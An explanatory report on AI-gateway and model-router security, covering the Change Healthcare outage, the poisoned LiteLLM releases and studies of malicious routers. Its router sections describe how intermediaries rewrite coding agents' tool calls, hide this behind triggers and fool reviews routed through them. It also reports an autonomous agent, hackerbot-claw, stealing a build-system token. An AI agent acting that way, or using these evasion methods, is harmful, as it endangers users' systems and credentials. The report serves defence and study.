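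Change had exclusivity clauses with more than a third of its clients, according to the Office of Financial Research. Some insurers accepted claims only through Change, under an arrangement it called a "managed gateway". When Change went down, even hospitals that had chosen a rival clearinghouse could not reach those insurers electronically. Change waived the clauses, possibly under pressure from regulators, but the insurers still had to build other connections.

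By early April, 48% of respondents to the first survey of doctors had engaged another clearinghouse. Pharmacies had moved much faster, probably mainly because many already had a working connection to a second switch. The American Hospital Association concluded that the damage to each hospital depended on its cash reserves, whether it had other suppliers and how heavily it relied on Change.

### The dispute over UnitedHealth's ownership

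UnitedHealth owns the largest health insurer in the United States, and Change carried claims for its competitors. The Justice Department sued in 2022 to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change, arguing that owning a "neutral player" would let it "tilt the playing field in its favor". UnitedHealth's side replied that internal barriers protected competitors' data. It also argued that clearinghouse services made up less than 1% of an insurer's costs, so UnitedHealth would gain nothing by treating rivals badly. The department lost in court, and UnitedHealth completed the purchase in October 2022. The attack showed that losing a service that made up so little of an insurer's costs could still stop its payments.

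After the attack, members of Congress asked whether UnitedHealth had become too big (The Minnesota Star Tribune (2024); Fierce Healthcare). UnitedHealth argued that a large owner could pay for a fast recovery. In his written testimony, Witty stressed that the company had used its "full resources", though he did not say that Change recovered faster because UnitedHealth owned it. UnitedHealth built a new technology environment in weeks, which he said would normally take many months, and lent billions of dollars through a payments network it already had.

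The lending is the strongest part of this argument, because an independent Change might not have been able to advance $6.5 billion. The evidence on security is less favourable. UnitedHealth had owned Change for 16 months when the attackers arrived, and had still not applied its own rule on multi-factor authentication to the portal they used. Nobody has shown that the purchase caused this weakness, and an independent Change might have had it too. The Justice Department's case was about competition, so the attack doesn't settle whether the department should have won.

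The loans also gave UnitedHealth power over the practices that took them. It lent about $9 billion in total and had recovered about $3.2 billion by April 2025, when the American Medical Association complained about strict repayment demands. Some practices reported that UnitedHealth was withholding payment for their claims until they repaid. UnitedHealth was their lender and one of their main insurers, and it owned the platform whose failure had made them borrow.

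### Security rules and lawsuits

HHS opened an investigation into Change and UnitedHealth in March 2024. It also proposed making multi-factor authentication compulsory under the Security Rule, the legal standard for protecting electronic health data. HHS still listed the change as a proposal on its website at the end of August 2026. A legal requirement would add penalties, but UnitedHealth's own policy already required multi-factor authentication. A regular, independent list of every portal that outsiders can reach would probably do more to find any that lack it.

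Nebraska was the first state to sue, in December 2024. It alleges that Change ran outdated, poorly separated systems and waited about five months to begin notifying victims. A judge has denied Change's motion to dismiss the case. A federal court in Minnesota is handling the suits by patients and medical providers together, and the providers' suits concern security failures and the terms of the loans, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2025).

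Two of UnitedHealth's shareholders, a Swedish fund manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund, sued its directors and executives on the company's behalf. They allege that the leadership ignored security lapses (Hughes 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*) and rushed to integrate Change so that nobody could undo the purchase (Potter 2026, *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. For family doctors, the remaining work is mostly reconciling old claims, repaying loans and dealing with legal matters, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage*.

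### How an AI gateway compares

Like a clearinghouse, an AI gateway handles every request, so an intruder can read the traffic, and the owner may have to shut the gateway down to make it safe. Failover between model companies doesn't help then, because the requests never reach them. Suppose a gateway is available 99.9% of the time in ordinary use, or down about nine hours a year, and has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a break-in that closes it for 30 days. Break-ins would then add an average of 36 hours of downtime a year, four times as much as ordinary faults. These figures are invented but not extreme. Extra copies of the gateway would hardly reduce the downtime from break-ins, since the owner would have to shut them all down.

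Both kinds of platform also collect sensitive data from many sources. A gateway holds provider keys, which attackers sought through poisoned LiteLLM releases in March 2026. Its owner can cancel a stolen key, but patients can't replace their medical histories. Prompts are more like medical claims in this respect, as the 2026 thefts from companies that receive requests through OpenRouter suggest. A clearinghouse has to handle personal details and keeps many of them, whereas an organisation that runs a gateway can choose not to store prompts. A company further along the chain may also struggle, as Change did, to work out whose data it has lost, because a router sends it requests from many customers under the router's own account.

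Leaving a gateway is usually easier than leaving a claims clearinghouse. Model companies generally accept requests from anyone with a valid key, so an organisation doesn't face anything like re-enrolling with 20 insurers. If it has its own accounts with the model companies and its applications use a common request format, it may need to change only an address and a key, which a small team could do in minutes. Switching takes longer if only the gateway has accounts, or if a router supplies models under its own contracts.

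The controls and reporting around the connection take longer to rebuild. An organisation with 40 services on one gateway has to recreate their budgets, permissions and privacy filters elsewhere, and connect its monitoring, billing reports and audit trail to the new system. Its lawyers and security staff may have to approve the new supplier before any customer data goes there, as Slack's did for its second cloud. A company that skips these steps in an emergency gets its models back quickly, but without the controls it bought the gateway for.

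An intruder may obtain every prompt if the gateway's logs store them in full, but without logs investigators can't work out which departments sent sensitive material during the intrusion, and so whom to warn. One compromise is to record only the time, team and type of data for each request, and to keep that record on a separate system with its own administrators. Backups of the gateway's settings and keys belong there too, because the attackers could reach Change's backups.

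## The poisoned LiteLLM releases, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway and library. These versions searched the computers they were installed on for passwords and keys, and sent what they found to the criminals. Whereas the intruders at Change Healthcare had to log in to the company's network, LiteLLM's users mostly downloaded the malware themselves, through automated systems that install the newest version of a program each time they run. In October, a separate attack put malware into another LiteLLM release.

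### Why LiteLLM sits next to so many keys

Applications that use the LiteLLM library usually keep their provider keys in environment variables, which are settings a program reads from the system it runs on. Database passwords and cloud credentials are often stored there too. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a gateway has the whole organisation's provider keys and may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal tools, so an intruder can reach much more than the gateway.

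Python programmers download software from a public catalogue called the Python Package Index, or PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's usual rate at 15 to 20 million installations a week. Many people have LiteLLM without having chosen it, because tools for building AI applications, such as DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, can install it as a component, as SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains.

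### From a security scanner to the package index

Most software projects have a build system, which automatically tests each change to the code, packages it and publishes new releases. LiteLLM's build system also ran Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Trend Micro considers scanners especially dangerous if attackers take control of them, because they need permission to read almost everything on the systems where they run.

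According to SOCRadar's timeline, the trouble began in late February, when an autonomous software agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's build system and took a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the thief may have seen the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so projects that requested a particular older version got malicious code as well.

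LiteLLM's build system always installed the newest version of Trivy. The malicious scanner could read the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, and on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52.

The security company CloudSEK (2026) initially reported that LiteLLM's build system had published the two versions, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a direct upload that bypassed the build system. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that both accounts were of one attack, with its own evidence covering the theft of the credential and LiteLLM's covering its use. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main version of its public source code, so users who inspected that code before installing would have seen nothing wrong.

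### What the malware collected

The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also read the environment variables that normally hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. It encrypted the data and sent it to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If that failed, it could upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, according to SOCRadar, so some organisations' secrets may have become public.

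The official Python security advisory, reposted by Schaumann (2026) in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, describes a program that the malware left behind. The program posed as a system telemetry service and contacted the attackers for further instructions. Deleting LiteLLM did not remove it.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in one of the gateway's main files and ran when a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malware ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even if nobody there used LiteLLM. To know whether it was at risk, an organisation had to find out where LiteLLM was installed, which is harder than finding out who was using it.

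The malware had a bug that kept starting copies of a process until machines ran out of memory. Engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM, and the advisory credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with reporting the problem. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

### Three contributing factors

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three factors in the compromise. Every step of the build system ran in one shared environment, so a compromised scanner could reach credentials meant for other steps. The publishing credentials were permanent and stored in environment variables. And LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner, Trivy, to an exact version. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attack.

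Pinning also protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the program and everything it needs to run. The image used a fixed list of component versions and did not rely on the packages from PyPI, so it did not fetch anything new that morning. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and people who installed from the source code were also unaffected. But anyone who built their own image that day with an instruction to install the current version of LiteLLM could have received the malware.

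### How long the versions were available

LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, puts the block at 13:38 UTC, 2 hours and 59 minutes after the first upload. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes.

PyPI is the best source on how long the malicious versions were available because it blocked them. Its download figures also make an estimate of 40 minutes very hard to believe. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. At the usual rate of about 1,500 to 2,000 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce at most 80,000 downloads, even if every user fetched the newest version. Over two and a half hours, 119,000 downloads is about 780 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned.

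The first user report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. By LiteLLM's account, the versions were available for only 40 minutes, so they had already been gone for more than half an hour. Neither LiteLLM's posts nor PyPI's report explains the 40-minute figure, which several later articles repeated. The difference of about half an hour between PyPI's and the NHS's estimates matters less, because LiteLLM tells users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, which covers all three estimates.

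### What the 2,500 and the 434,000 count

In August 2026, CloudSEK announced that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines (the series of steps that a build system runs). SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* quotes CloudSEK's warning that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that every listed organisation was compromised. However, the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the attack as "impacting" all of them.

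CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the 434,000 are captured files and events in which data left a machine. They are not separate pipelines, because one file corresponds roughly to one run of one job, and a busy company may run the same job thousands of times.

A day later, the security company Hudson Rock published its own analysis, summarised by GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys. Hudson Rock found 433,909 files in an archive of stolen data and could link 118,829 of them, or 27%, to 2,488 corporate internet domains. Many of the others contained working passwords but nothing to identify the owner, so nobody can warn those organisations. Some links are misleading. One file contained an email address from the radio company SiriusXM but came from the systems of its subsidiary AdsWizz.

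SOCRadar's analysis found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations in the data, or 95%, first appeared before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions were released. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after TeamPCP built its malicious version of the Trivy scanner. Contrary to the usual account, the well-known figures therefore mostly describe thefts through Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appeared on or after 24 March, but this is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, because the LiteLLM malware may also have stolen from organisations already on the list or from ones that nobody can identify.

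The number of secrets per organisation is no better a measure of harm. One organisation's 3,459 secrets came from six files, and Volkswagen's entry has 2,242 runs and no secrets.

Few cases have been confirmed, but they are serious. The AI company Mercor said the poisoned LiteLLM versions had affected it. The security company Checkmarx lost control of code repositories through the Trivy attack. The EU's computer emergency team concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission account at AWS and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. In July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to keep using the stolen credentials long after the theft.

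### Attacks on running gateways

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate. It checked 20 earlier PyPI releases against its source code and found them clean. On 30 March it announced version 1.83.0, made with a new build system that kept testing, scanning and publishing separate. It also began to digitally sign its Docker images, which lets users check that an image came from LiteLLM and that nobody has changed it since.

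These repairs protected the way LiteLLM distributed its software, but attackers could also attack running gateways directly. In April, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the code that checks API keys, and attackers began exploiting it within 36 hours, according to SC Media. Itai Goldman of Miggo Security told the magazine that this was a more direct threat than the March attack. An attacker needed no credentials and did not have to wait for someone to install a poisoned package.

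*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a Wiz scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the public internet. Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key. The scan did not cover gateways inside private networks, which are probably better protected on average. Wiz's researchers then used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to look for flaws in LiteLLM's code. They found one that let strangers open a session with the part of the gateway that connects AI agents to tools, and another that let an administrator run any program on the gateway's machine with full privileges. An attacker with a default master key could use the second flaw to steal the gateway's cloud credentials.

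In October, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported more vulnerabilities of the kind her title describes.

Wiz also ran decoy servers for 90 days to see what attackers would do with AI software, including LiteLLM. Some attackers used the decoys to mine cryptocurrency, as they would any other computer. Others knew LiteLLM well and looked for the master key in the running program's memory, because it was not in any file on the disk. They also asked the gateway which model was answering, probably to decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the victim's paid capacity or move on. Wiz doesn't say how many attacks it recorded, so the study is better evidence of methods than of how often gateways are attacked.

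### The October release

The October attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when a settings file containing the master key to an experimental internal system was added to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. AI agents used that system to propose code changes. The team deleted the file about three hours later and noted that it had to cancel the key, but nobody did. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the full sequence.

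On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed permission only to propose changes, but this token gave control of every repository. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers and to search other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish, to release bug fixes faster. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off protections on the release process, pointed the process at malicious code, and used two stolen tokens to start and approve the release. Wang notes that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the approval rule anyway.

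Version 1.107.0 appeared at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI version was frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

The official Docker image was safe in March, but in October it contained the malware. This exposed users who followed a moving label such as "latest", but not those who had pinned an earlier version.

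Microsoft found that the October malware also queried the gateway's database, which GitGuardian says holds the provider keys. LiteLLM encrypts those keys, but this probably offers little protection against malware running inside a gateway, because a working gateway needs the secret that decrypts them.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, or about 480 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The rate may have fallen because more users were pinning their versions, but the counts come from different organisations and may not be comparable. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

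### One key store or many scattered keys

Leaving keys with individual teams in response to these attacks would carry its own risk, because scattered keys leak constantly. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year, according to Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026*. That total includes all kinds of secrets, not just AI keys. GitGuardian's report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), adds that private repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets, and that 28% of leaks start outside code, in tools such as Slack.

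Centralising keys can reduce the average number that leak, but it makes them more likely to leak together. If 40 services each hold a key with a 5% chance of leaking in a year, the organisation loses two keys a year on average, and the chance of losing at least one is 87%. If it keeps all 40 in a gateway with a 2% chance of a breach in a year, it loses 0.8 keys a year on average. It loses no keys in most years, but a breach exposes all 40 at once.

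Losing everything at once may be worse than losing the same number of keys one at a time, since engineers have to replace all the keys in a hurry while every service waits. If p is the yearly chance that a scattered key leaks, q the chance of a gateway breach, and k the number of times worse each loss is when all the keys go together, then centralising reduces the expected harm when

k × q < p

If p is 5% and k is 3, the gateway's chance of a breach must be below 1.7% a year. A carefully run gateway on a private network might meet that standard, but one on the public internet with the default master key almost certainly would not.

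The calculation also assumes that scattered keys leak independently, but the March attack showed that they may not. A company whose 40 services all ran the malicious Trivy in their build systems could have lost 40 sets of credentials in a few days. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that 157 of the organisations in CloudSEK's data had OpenAI keys exposed this way. If those build systems had held only virtual keys for a gateway on a private network, the thieves could not have used the keys from outside that network.

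Centralising access can reduce the number of suppliers an application has to trust. In May 2026, TeamPCP poisoned the Python package that the French model company Mistral provides to its customers. The attack did not affect LiteLLM, which calls Mistral's API directly instead of using the package (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral attack). A programmer who had avoided LiteLLM by installing each provider's own package would have been exposed. An organisation could instead use an outside router, but then it has to trust the router's operator to be honest.

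A gateway creates new places where keys can leak. Days before the March attack, LiteLLM disclosed that it had written callers' keys to some of its logs in readable form, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could see them.

For most organisations with more than a few services, a gateway is probably the better choice if they can keep it off the public internet and make somebody responsible for updating it. Those that can't would be safer with separate keys, each with a low spending limit. Large organisations can also run several gateways, such as one per division, so that one breach exposes only some of the keys.

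### Measures that reduce the blast radius

The March and October attacks on LiteLLM were different enough that comparing them can test the usual advice. The table shows how each recommended measure would probably have affected each attack.

| Measure | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Users pin an exact earlier version | Safe | Safe |
| Users wait three days before installing a new version | Safe | Safe |
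| Users check signatures | Could have exposed the direct upload, had LiteLLM signed its packages then | No help, because LiteLLM's own system signed the release |
| Maintainer uses short-lived publishing credentials | The scanner would have found no permanent one to steal | No help, because the attacker used the real release process |
| Maintainer gives each key only the access it needs | The scanner could not have published releases | The attacker could not have controlled every repository |
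| Maintainer cancels exposed keys at once | Aqua could have stopped the chain before it reached LiteLLM | LiteLLM could have stopped the chain in May |

Pinning a version is safest when the installer also checks the file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents. TeamPCP got around version labels by redirecting them, but it could not have given a different file the same hash. But pinned software does not receive security fixes until somebody changes the pin.

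Waiting has the same drawback. PyPI suggests a delay of, for example, three days, which would have protected users from all three malicious LiteLLM releases. It would also have left gateways open to the April flaw, which attackers were exploiting within 36 hours. PyPI therefore advises combining the delay with a scan for known vulnerabilities, so that users install security fixes immediately. Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the malware. PyPI relies on security researchers who scan new packages, but the March malware was discovered because users' machines crashed. If everyone waited, detection would depend more on the researchers.

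To help users who need to patch quickly, LiteLLM now sends fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry before publishing them, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Until the fix is published, organisations without access to the registry remain exposed, though attackers also have less information. In November, LiteLLM also stopped signing releases with a stored key, which a thief could copy. This change would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker did not need to steal the signing key.

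If an organisation's own keys expire quickly, a thief has less time to use them. The October attacker was testing AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the upload. Credentials that lasted an hour would probably have expired by then, while ones that lasted a day would still have worked. But malware that stays on a machine can steal each new credential as it arrives, so short expiry times help most when the theft happens once, as on a temporary build machine.

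Restricting outgoing connections helps with both problems. A gateway needs to reach its model providers and a few internal systems, and a rule blocking everything else would have stopped the March malware from sending keys to the attackers' address. Kurmi, whose company sells a tool that restricts connections from build systems, recommends doing so there too. This is harder on a build machine because it usually has to reach GitHub, which the malware could use as a second way to send data out.

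To detect theft, GitGuardian recommends planting canary tokens (which it sells) among real credentials, since the March malware collected the files where people tend to put them. If a stolen file doesn't name a company, an alert from a canary token may be the only warning its owner would ever get.

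## A test of 428 model routers, April 2026

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers that sell or give away access to AI models. Nine inserted malicious code into models' answers, and 17 used fake AWS keys that the researchers had planted in the traffic. A router's operator doesn't need to break in, because customers send it their requests, whereas the LiteLLM attackers had to poison a release before they could steal anyone's secrets.

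### What a router can read and change

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between two computers so that nobody in between can read the traffic. When a customer uses a router, the first encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and sends it to the model company over a second one. The answer returns the same way. The router therefore has the full text of everything that passes through it, including prompts, files that an AI agent has read and any passwords in those files.

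A request may pass through several routers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The reseller uses a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller and can't see the rest of the chain. If one router in the chain alters an answer, the others won't detect it, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

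A digital signature from the model company could reveal such changes, but Liu and colleagues knew of no major company that signs its tool calls for customers to check. Some companies sign parts of their answers for their own use. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning, and Google signs Gemini's reasoning and tool calls, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Each company checks its signature when the application sends the material back with a later request. Customers can't use these signatures to tell whether a router changed the answer on the way.

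Changing a tool call can have more immediate effects than changing a sentence. Suppose a user asks an agent to save meeting notes as notes.txt. The model returns a sentence for the user ("I'll save these as notes.txt") and a tool call to create the file. If a router changes a date in the sentence, the user may notice, and nothing happens until somebody acts on the wrong date. If the router changes the file name in the tool call to draft.txt, the program creates draft.txt immediately, while the user still sees notes.txt on the screen. The program accepts the altered call because its format is valid. This change only misplaces a file, but the same kind of change to an instruction that installs software could put an attacker's program on the user's computer.

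### How the researchers tested the routers

The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They found 400 free routers in public online communities, most of them running one of two open-source programs, sub2api and new-api. Most of the 428 came from Chinese-language sites. People use routers partly because they are cheap and partly because some model companies restrict direct access in certain countries.

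*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can do no real damage. The agent worked on realistic tasks that required it to run commands, install software and edit files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and recorded unexpected network connections, changed files and new processes. A second agent then reviewed the suspicious cases and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

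The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also included AWS canary tokens in the traffic, and counted a router as stealing credentials only if somebody later used the token sent through it. This missed any thief who kept a token for future use, so the count is a minimum. The researchers also planted the private key to a wallet containing a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether.

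| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the insertion behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The loss from the wallet was less than $50.

These numbers are too small to show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. One case among 28 paid routers is a rate of 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 18%. Eight cases among 400 free routers is a rate of 2%, with an interval from 0.9% to 3.9%. The absence of credential theft among paid routers is also weak evidence, because if they stole credentials at the same rate as free routers, a sample of 28 would include no cases about 30% of the time.

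The two routers with triggers are the most worrying for anyone who plans to test a router before using it. One began to alter tool calls only after 50 requests, so a short trial would not have revealed the changes. The other altered them only for projects in Rust or Go, and only when the agent appeared to be in "YOLO mode", in which it runs commands without asking the user.

### Leaked keys and weakly protected routers

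A router can also expose its customers when its operator means no harm. Operators need accounts with model companies, and some get cheap keys from forums and chat groups. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used 100 million tokens with it, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of the coding tool Codex. At least one session contained several credentials. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator had used the key directly or whether it had passed through a longer chain. Either way, the key's owner could read the traffic of people who had probably never heard of the owner.

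In the second study, the researchers set up decoy routers with known weaknesses on 20 domains and others with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of this was probably automated scanning, but some of the decoys became part of working chains that served other people's agents. They processed about 2 billion tokens and roughly 13 gigabytes of prompts and answers. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

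The researchers could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was already running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker would not have needed a trigger or any other disguise. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers from this traffic.

### What the 2% rate covers

Nine of the 428 routers, about 2%, were malicious, but the sample consisted of resale shops and free community services. It did not include OpenRouter, LiteLLM or the private gateways of large companies. Established services have contracts and reputations to lose, so their rate is probably lower, but the study provides no evidence on this. The 2% is also a share of routers rather than traffic, so one popular malicious router could affect more people than eight obscure ones.

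The study may have missed some malicious routers within the market it covers. If a router altered 1% of its tool calls at random, 300 tests would catch it about 95% of the time. But a router that alters tool calls only in Go projects could pass any number of tests on Python projects. A trigger may also depend on the time of day, the tool the agent is using or a word in the prompt. The researchers found two routers with triggers because their tests happened to activate them.

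*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 English-language routers that accept cards or PayPal. It requested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers about code and software installation. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if 2% of routers were malicious, a sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. The tests may also have missed tampering triggered only by working agents, because they used separate questions with no planted credentials and did not execute the answers.

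Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. Four routers returned tool calls in response to requests that had explicitly forbidden them. One router made 24 of the 30 calls, and there were none when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The calls were for a dummy tool, so a fault in translating requests between formats is a plausible explanation. Five routers reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the model company did for identical requests. For one short question, three of them reported about 4,400 tokens instead of 36. The routers may have added hidden instructions to the prompts, or they may have miscounted. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, which charged for the extra tokens.

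Some routers may also have supplied a different model from the one the customer requested. Wu and colleagues compared routers' answers to factual and reasoning questions with those from the official services. They found significant differences at seven of the ten cheaper routers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The gap between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and hidden instructions or different settings could also have changed the answers. A customer who sees only the model's name on the answer can't tell which explanation is correct.

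### What coding agents do with altered tool calls

Liu and colleagues built their own malicious router and sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. In at least 99.6% of cases, the altered call reached the program in a valid format. The test showed that the programs did not check where a call came from. It did not measure how often they would have executed the altered calls, because permission requests or a sandbox might have blocked some.

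In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues followed altered calls through to execution. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection. They first recorded a normal run of each task, then replayed the model's recorded answers through a test router, which altered one answer per run at a randomly chosen point. They used recorded answers so that differences would come from the tampering and not from the model's natural variation.

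The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running harmful code, introducing bugs, stealing data and supply-chain attacks. Testing each call on three tasks gave 1,200 runs for each combination of settings. They also tried four levels of disguise. At the simplest, the router replaced the model's whole answer with the malicious call. At the second, it added the call to the genuine answer, and at the third, it also rewrote the model's explanation to fit. At the fourth, a model regenerated the entire answer with the malicious call included, leaving no visible sign that the call had been inserted.

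None of the four agents blocked any of the malicious calls at any level. Stricter built-in settings did not help either. Claude Code has a planning mode that is supposed to only read files, but the restriction consists of instructions to the model, so it had no effect on a call the model had not written. Some agents can ask a model to review commands before running them, but those requests passed through the same router, so the commands and their review both depended on it.

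Users would have had trouble detecting the attack from the quality of the work. When Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code with four models, the attack reduced the share of tasks completed by less than one percentage point with two of them and by about seven points with the other two.

The 0% result does not apply when a person reads and approves every command. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode because it depends on such approvals. The study used only three tasks and ran each combination of task and malicious call once per setting. It is strong evidence that these agents do not detect altered calls on their own, but weaker evidence about how much damage a real attack would do.

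### Filters on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without help from the router or the model company. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved internet domains or install unapproved software packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky command patterns. A transparency log records requests and answers so investigators can examine them later. The table shows how the defences performed on examples the researchers generated themselves.

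| Defence | Altered command | Substituted software package | Attack hidden behind a trigger | Harmless calls blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

At these rates, an agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls a day would trigger about two false alarms from the gate and 13 from the screening. When the researchers adjusted the screening to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the substituted packages.

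The gate's perfect score is misleading, because an attacker who knows about the gate can put the malicious file on an approved domain. In a simple test of this attack, the gate failed every time. Fu and colleagues also found much worse results for a similar list, which blocked only 31% to 44% of malicious calls. The list could not recognise some attacks, such as writing faulty code into a file, which involves no download or installation. Between 30% and 44% of the calls the list blocked were harmless.

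Fu and colleagues also had separate models review the tool calls through direct connections to the model companies. These reviewers blocked between 39% and 64% of malicious calls, depending on the model and how heavily the calls were disguised. They did better than the agents' built-in reviews, which relied on the router. But an organisation with a trusted direct connection for the reviewer could often use it for the agent too, and would then not need the router.

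After an incident, the customer can use the log to identify which sessions used a bad router and which passwords the operator may have seen, though the log cannot prevent an attack. It takes little storage, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, or 1.26 gigabytes for a million calls. The customer should remove secrets from the log and store it where the router can't reach it.

Crosley advises against using an outside router for any agent that runs commands without approval. A sandbox limits the damage from a bad command, and keeping passwords out of the agent's files limits what a router can steal. An organisation can also avoid relying on an unknown operator by running its own gateway. However, intruders can take over gateway software, as they did with LiteLLM.

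### Routers inside attested hardware

Another approach is to build a router whose operator can't see or change the traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, AEGIS, that uses an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes the program inside the enclave and signs the result, so a customer can confirm remotely which program is running.

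With AEGIS, the operator publishes the program's source code, and the customer checks it, builds it and records the hash. Before each session, a small program on the customer's computer compares that hash with the one in the signed statement. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave; otherwise, it sends nothing. The enclave forwards the request to one of the model companies' addresses built into its code and returns the answer unchanged. The operator's ordinary software still handles customer accounts and billing, but it receives only details such as token counts and timing.

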